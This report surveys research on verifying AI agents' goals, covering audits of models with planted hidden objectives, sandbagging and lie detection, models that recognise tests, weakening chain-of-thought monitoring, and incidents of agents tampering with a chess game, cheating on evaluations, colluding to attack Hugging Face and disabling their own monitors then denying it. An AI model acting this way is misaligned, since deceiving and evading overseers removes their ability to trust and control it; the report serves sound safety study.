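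If an agent has not failed in n trials, a common statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the trials are independent and the true rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is about 0.3 per cent.

The rule is correct, even for the two-faced agent, which never fails while the truster is watching. But it assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail, so it covers later episodes only if conditions stay the same, including whether the agent is watched. If half of the agent's later work goes unobserved, the 1,000 episodes provide no evidence about that half, and the overall failure rate could be just over 50 per cent without contradicting the bound.

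To change the odds, the truster needs episodes in which the two agents would act differently. Suppose the two-faced agent misbehaves in a tenth of the episodes it believes to be unobserved, and she secretly watches 50 of these. The chance that it behaves well in all 50 is about 0.5 per cent (0.9 to the power 50). If she sees no misbehaviour, the odds in favour of the loyal agent rise from 90 to 1 to about 17,000 to 1. This works only if the agent doesn't know that she is watching, and some AI models can recognise a test.

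*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods such as inverse reinforcement learning can identify an agent's goals only under certain assumptions, including that its behaviour doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. If the agent can tell when someone is evaluating it, a finite number of behavioural tests may therefore not be enough to identify its goal.

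### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

A more modest project is to choose a goal and measure how strongly a system pursues it. Following Dennett, MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on how much better one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues the goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They consider hypothetical cheese-seekers of every level of skill and use the one that predicts the mouse best, which also succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for random guessing:

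(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. We can read the score as strength of evidence. If the mouse chooses the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the best cheese-seeking hypothesis makes its choices about 47 times as probable as random guessing does.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This would distinguish a mouse that finds the cheese from one that avoids it, but not a mouse that likes cheese from one that hates it and always fails to avoid it.

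The measure also gives a clumsy mouse a lower score than a skilful one that is no keener on cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They ask how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are inaccurate. The researchers tested how well the model can measure in a separate task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm. It then scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over random towers out of a possible 2 cm.

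They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, and every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Encouraging instructions helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of each model. These models are now old, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

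Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring, so a low score could mean that it was pursuing a different goal. They also assume that a model does its best on the separate tasks. If it held back there, they would underestimate its ability and overestimate how hard it was trying.

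Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. A truster can accept much of this without giving up, because she only needs to know whether the descriptions that still fit would lead to different results for her, not which one is correct. She can't learn that from the measures unless she thinks of those descriptions and tests them.

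Newer research examines a system's internals as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, each shown to it in full as text. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and those with more walls, but did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal.

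Arghal and colleagues also placed keys on some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who had watched it only on the grids with doors could not have known that it would sometimes pick up keys it did not need, because on those grids it needed the key to reach the goal.

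To find out why the model made wrong moves, they trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often still pursuing its goal when it made a wrong move, but had represented the grid incorrectly.

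The evidence is still weak. A wrong move can fit the reconstructed grid by luck, since there are only four directions. In preliminary tests, altering the model's activity in a single layer, at the points the probes read, did not change its moves, so the model may not use the information in the form the probes found. Arghal and colleagues also chose the goal themselves and put it in the model's instructions. Their probes were designed to locate that goal and could not have discovered one the researchers did not already know about.

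## Audits of AI models with planted hidden goals

Researchers test whether investigators can find a model's hidden goal by planting one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a goal without disclosing it. Other teams, who know only that something may be wrong with the model, examine it and report what they think its goal is. The first team knows the planted goal, so it can score their answers. This isn't possible with an ordinary model, whose behaviour fits many goals.

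### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this design in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their planted goal imitated a real weakness in how companies train language models. A program called a reward model scores a language model's answers in place of human judges, and training favors answers that score well. If the reward model has biases, the language model may learn to exploit them instead of giving people what they want. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases and trained a model to exploit them.

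Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training, which had three stages.

1. The model learned about the biases from invented documents. According to one of them, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong.
2. The researchers trained it to act on most of the biases in its answers, and kept a few back as a test.
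3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The third stage fits the planted goal because one of the invented biases is that reward models severely penalise any answer admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour. A model that seeks high scores therefore has a reason to conceal their effect. In the replication, the model also exploited the held-out biases, which suggests it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

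Four teams investigated the original model, and three of them found the objective. Between them, the teams used behavioural tests, tools for inspecting the model's internal activity, and searches of its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The data were unusually revealing because they included documents that described the biases outright.

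Auditors also used unusual prompts to get the model to mention its biases. It did so in 1.2 per cent of samples when made to write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4 per cent when given a text about "the assistant" to continue. Both methods failed almost completely on the replicated model after its third stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But in the original model the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor without that knowledge.

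A later method compares a model's predictions before and after the training that planted its goal. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the words whose probabilities changed most included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another of the biases) and "AI", the theme all the biases share. This method removes much of the guesswork from the search, but the auditor needs a copy of the model from before the goal was planted.

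### Automated auditors

Researchers can run a program through the same game many times, whereas people can play only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent, built in 2025, that could chat with the model from the March game, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the company ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

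Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. But somebody would have to pick the right answer from ten reports, most of them wrong. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

Auditing a model with one planted goal provides little evidence about other goals, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring one country's interests. They planted each behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

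| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers whose first words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and reports from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

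The three best methods need no access to the model's internals. They worked because a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the auditing agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The attempt to make models more honest made the audits worse, because the altered models often claimed faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

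Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this once in 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded eight times, because it could use features about regulation and criticism of government to choose its questions. But two of the prompting methods succeeded 15 times. Another model cheated on programming tests. The internal tool showed features connected with programming competitions, which were a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

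Anthropic found internal inspection essential in the March game, and the way the goal was planted may explain why internal tools helped less in AuditBench. In AuditBench, these tools raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations, and slightly lowered the success rate on models with the stronger training against confession. The model in the March game had also learned from documents.

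### Hidden ability and open sabotage

All of these auditors knew there was something to find, so they ran no risk of accusing a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that risk. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test, as a model might if a high score would lead people to restrict it. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them habits that looked suspicious.

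After 160 hours of work, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They had misclassified one of the sandbaggers and all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they got two right, while coin tosses would typically get two or three. Probes of internal activity had correctly flagged a sandbagger in the first round, but they also responded to the harmless oddities, and the team had trouble knowing when to trust their results.

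The experiment's one practical result was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to a truster who only needs to know how capable a model is, since she can use the restored score without knowing whether the model had been hiding anything.

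Auditors do much better when the model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor held about 2,100 simulated conversations with each of these and with two harmless versions. A researcher then read the most suspicious transcripts and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

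Without him, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall summaries left this out, and the sabotage was obscured in the average scores by many lesser faults. All three saboteurs misbehaved openly at least some of the time, so the result applies to the easiest version of the problem, which is all that Treutlein and colleagues claim.

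### A competition to catch lying models

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a month-long competition to detect lies by language models. Nineteen teams submitted entries. EleutherAI, a research group that held the lead for most of the month, has published an account of the competition.

The suspect models had between 27 and 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model further, and consult a trusted judge, a weaker model with 9 billion parameters. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's internal activity.

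To decide what counted as a lie, the organisers asked each model about a topic several times without any pressure to deceive. If it gave a consistent answer, they took that as its belief and counted any later statement contradicting it as a lie. This definition doesn't require any intention to mislead, so a model lies even if it explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a false answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

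Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, averaged over three families of models. Guessing would score 0.5. Iris and Notus are the two sets of conversations that the teams could practise on.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' trusted judge, conversation only | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe of internal activity | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
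| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

A team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 without access to the models' internals and 0.97 with it. The final ranking depends on conversations the teams have not seen, and the organisers had not announced it when the account appeared. Access to internals raised both teams' scores by only about 0.02, and EleutherAI's white-box detector was mostly its black-box detector with some internal signals added.

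Probes were also inconsistent. EleutherAI later tested five of them on a much wider range of deceptions. Each worked well on some kinds, but on at least one kind it gave lies systematically lower suspicion scores than honest answers. An auditor using such a probe would need to know which kind of lie she was facing before she could interpret the scores.

The black-box result has a weakness that matters more under Vingean uncertainty. EleutherAI collected 120 trivia questions, half that a suspect model could answer reliably and half that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know. Nothing in the reply distinguished the lies from the truth, but three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. The judges seem to have relied on their own knowledge. Models learn from much the same texts, so if one can answer a question,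 another probably can too.

This works only when the suspect's knowledge overlaps with the judge's. A chess beginner can tell that someone is lying about how a knight moves, but not about whether a sacrifice is sound. EleutherAI doubts that a weaker judge would work well when the suspect is doing original research, where it may lie in how it weighs the evidence. Even a perfect lie detector would not find every hidden objective, because an agent can pursue one by leaving things out or by giving true advice, as Aphyer mostly did in the deception game.

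### Models that recognise a test

A model could pass an audit as the two-faced agent did, by behaving well only when observed. To do so it would need evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, argue that this gives only a lower bound, and cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive versions of Claude:

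| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned unprompted that it was in a test | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests. The second row isn't conclusive either, because asking the model about a test may prompt it to notice one.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In September 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, in which suppressing such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some kinds of misconduct more likely. Other studies link spontaneous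 awareness of being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on openly available models in which adding or removing these thoughts had little or no effect.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

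Auditors could try to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its internal activity, but to check such a method they need to know when the model is aware. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of internal methods that had no information about the symbol, and none reliably predicted when it would appear. The task should have been fairly easy, because the model relied on obvious cues. When told only that it belonged to the fictional family of models that use the symbol, it marked 99.7 per cent of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, but only 5 per cent of a set of harmful requests designed to test its safety.

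The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its scenarios from. Their realism score, which compares the auditor's transcripts with real ones, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The tested model's rate of cheating did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic tests had apparently not understated it by much.

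### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and sometimes it reveals a goal directly. One of the Claude saboteurs wrote that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Such reasoning gives an auditor an account, in ordinary language, of why the agent is about to act, which a chess engine's opponent never gets.

This source of evidence has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model in September, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's technical report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information the written reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. In some tests, Astra underperformed on purpose or carried out sabotage without the monitors detecting it.

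These were mostly tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. The same document also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. However, part of any fall in flags could come from monitors being able to see less, and it is hard to tell how much without evidence from outside the model's written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning.

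Suppose that an innocent model's reasoning always looks innocent, and a guilty model's reasoning reveals its guilt 80 per cent of the time. Clean reasoning then lowers the odds of guilt by a factor of five. If only 40 per cent of guilty models reveal their guilt, clean reasoning lowers the odds by a factor of about 1.7, although the clean transcripts would look the same to an auditor in both cases.

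Future designs may leave even less reasoning for people to read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by OpenAI's use of a design called looped Transformers in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

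### Does a planted goal resemble a real one?

The success rates above may be a poor guide to real audits, because planted goals could be either easier or harder to find than goals that arise by accident in training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their AuditBench models may be too easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely.

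Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been unrealistically hard to catch. The team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to plan, and could leave traces. But it might also adapt to the investigation, which theirs could not.

A plausible origin for the planted goal can narrow the gap. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a forum post, argues that findings carry over better when the planted goal arises roughly as the real one would, for example when a model is rewarded for cheating and develops worse behavior as a result. The March 2025 model partly meets this standard. Real models do exploit flaws in reward models, but they don't learn to do so from 52 invented facts.

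### What a failed search is worth

Suppose a truster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. How much this should reassure her depends on how often the audit would have found such a goal. If it never accuses harmless models, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Share of hidden goals the audit would find | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result |
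|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 0% | 10% |

The second row uses the best overall rate in AuditBench, and the third uses the average rate on its hardest group of models. Both rates overstate the auditor's ability, because the auditor had ten guesses and a scorer who knew the answer.

Repeating the audit helps less than one might hope, because auditors with the same tools tend to miss the same things. If each audit had an independent 22 per cent chance of finding a hidden goal, ten clean results would bring the probability that the model has one below 1 per cent. But in AuditBench, none of the internal tools helped the agent notice a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, however many times it tried.

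The result also depends on what the auditor thinks of trying. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure how readily models cheat on impossible programming tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores changed even though the models under audit stayed the same. In one case, giving the auditor records of the model's earlier tests raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of the effect remained when the auditor saw only a short summary of what the tests were about. In another, supplying a real program as background lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

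In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances (bottom row of the table). The loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time in conversations that met the conditions. Auditors who didn't know whom the models favoured tried each of five methods 30 times on each model and never found the loyalty. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate below about 10 per cent, but only for conversations like the auditors' own.

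Knowing the politician's name helped a little, and the best method then succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model. A language model that read samples of the training data did much better. It could pick out the planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as they became rarer. As in March 2025, the most useful evidence came from the model's training, which people outside the company that built it can seldom examine.

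## AI agents that reached their targets by unapproved means

An agent can cause trouble even when its goal is not hidden, if the people who set the goal have not ruled out every unwelcome way of reaching it. Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure of success in a way that defeats what its author wanted. For example, if a town pays a bounty for each dead rat, people may start breeding rats. Someone who is sure that an agent will succeed therefore still has to ask whether she will like how it does so.

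### Beating a chess engine off the board

Early in 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game.

López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that, over several hundred trials, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37 per cent and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview won this way, in 6 per cent of its games, so about one attempt in six worked. Klein writes in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that o1-preview sometimes ran a second copy of the chess engine Stockfish for its own use, and sometimes replaced its opponent or rewrote the position on the board. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never interfered until the researchers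 told them that Stockfish was exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion", after which they did so more than two-thirds of the time.

Elo ratings forecast results only when both sides play on the board, so a spectator who relied on them to predict that o1-preview would lose every game would have been wrong in 6 per cent of games. She could have foreseen the danger by asking what else the model could do on the computer. When Palisade asked several language models how they would beat a chess engine, their suggestions included changing the game's program to force a win. But such a list doesn't show which method a model will use, or whether it will use any. The same model interfered in some games and not in others, and the researchers could not explain why.

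o1-preview's written reasoning gives some evidence of its aim. In a losing position, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*).

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to calling this cheating. He thought the model had solved its task with the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. David Joerg of Chess.com thought the model had been too literal, and that people need to state their rules. López adds that breaking an explicit rule would have been more serious.

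These objections to the word are fair, but a person who trusts the agent still gets a result she didn't want, whether the agent broke a rule or was never given one. The objections matter more for choosing a remedy, because if the critics are right, an explicit rule should prevent most of the trouble.

Palisade's paper, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, is now old, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication on 2026 models. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) lists a somewhat newer model, o3, among those that interfered. It also notes that Palisade's design forces a conflict between honesty and winning. The rates therefore measure what models did when they faced that conflict, not how often it arises in ordinary work.

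### One model with three scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide what counts as success when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

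METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates from the same set of attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
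|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how the same record can produce such different figures. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four as intended, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so it is below eight hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above eight hours under the other two.

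Leaving out the doubtful attempts removes the tasks on which the model cheats, so it is not a neutral compromise. For Sol, the exclusion left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The correct figure depends on which means are considered acceptable. A manager who wants to know how often Sol will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone guarding a computer system against Sol should count a successful exploit as success, because that is the kind of ability she has to worry about. Counting cheating as failure can still overrate a model whose cheating goes undetected, and it may underrate one that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly.

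METR had expected some cheating and already had a rule for handling it. But cheating was so common that the rule could not produce a reliable number, and METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It instead judged Sol's ability from the general trend and from other test results, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

METR mainly tested what Sol could do, so it did not fully assess Sol's aims, though it noted a tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. Seeing this tendency somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

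*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes new tasks that are longer or depend more on judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Such a task has no automatic scorer for a model to exploit, but a person has to be able to judge the work.

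### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a target program through one particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

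Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a safety organisation, and the third is chief scientist of another, Redwood Research.

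Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that the weakness agents were required to use does not help in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* cites OpenAI's figure that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

Bergstrom's defence of o1-preview does not work for these agents, because their instructions limited them to the intended weakness. They discussed this rule at length and put great effort into getting round it. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious, but another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that actually alerted one.

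### What the agents were after

One explanation is that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Fortune reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for those answers. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the tasks.

However, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they obtained the codes, so instead of simply submitting them, they looked for a way to make a calculated code look like an honest result. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this search. The agents mainly hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would reveal how the scorer worked.

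The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. An attacker could have several reasons, so the agents also chose one main reason for each. By this count, about 60 per cent wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent wanted solutions or records. Some of that 30 per cent may have wanted the records to learn about the scorer. Nobody had time to check the labels carefully, and they came from GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

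The agents' actions are stronger evidence, and they fit an interest in the scorer better than a search for answers. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so there was no answer for them to steal. In the two days before the attack, they spent most of their effort on ways to deceive the scorer, such as swapping the target program for an easier one or falsifying the record of their actions. One of the main organisers had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would help with the swap, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection.

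Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying reports by Fortune and the New York Times, gives another motive, that the agents attacked to hide their earlier cheating. This agrees with Wijk and colleagues if the agents were hiding it from the scorer. Hiding it from people would be a different and more worrying claim, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of that, and they add that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

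Financiarul also reports an explanation by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its mark. This explains why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why they chose Hugging Face.

In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the codes. They could have submitted the calculated codes at once and received full marks. ITWeb reports that, by OpenAI's account, none of their further work improved their scores. An observer who knew exactly how the scorer worked, and assumed that the agents wanted high marks, would have expected them to submit the codes and stop. To predict the attack, the observer would also have needed to know about the agents' mistaken belief.

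She might have been wrong about the goal too. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, to send the other agents information about the scorer. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training might explain the experiments, but it was outside the scope of the inquiry.

### The warnings

OpenAI's report shows that much of this had happened before. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried to break through to the internet. Within a few days, agents were leaving each other notes, and by 26 May some had got online. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline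 and fixed the weaknesses it had found, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

Someone who had put these events together could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would again look for a way out and confer, but hardly that a mistaken belief about a scorer would lead hundreds of them to Hugging Face. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted". That fairly describes the kind of behaviour, but a security team also needs to know which systems to protect.

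### Two monitors switched off in October

OpenAI has since reported two smaller incidents whose cause it could not determine, both described in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system, with instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. It switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not.

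OpenAI is still investigating whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Either would explain the first incident, since an alert is a kind of message. The agent's denial in the second incident fits evasion better, although an agent that had lost track of what it had deleted might have given the same answer. OpenAI could learn more by repeating the first job without the instruction about messages. If the agent was only taking that instruction too literally, it should then leave the alerts on.

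### How often this happens

People report incidents like these because they are remarkable, and seldom report runs in which nothing happened. Financiarul, again relaying Fortune, mentions more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories escaped their test environments. The same laboratories run tens of thousands of training exercises at a time, so this count alone does not show how often agents escape.

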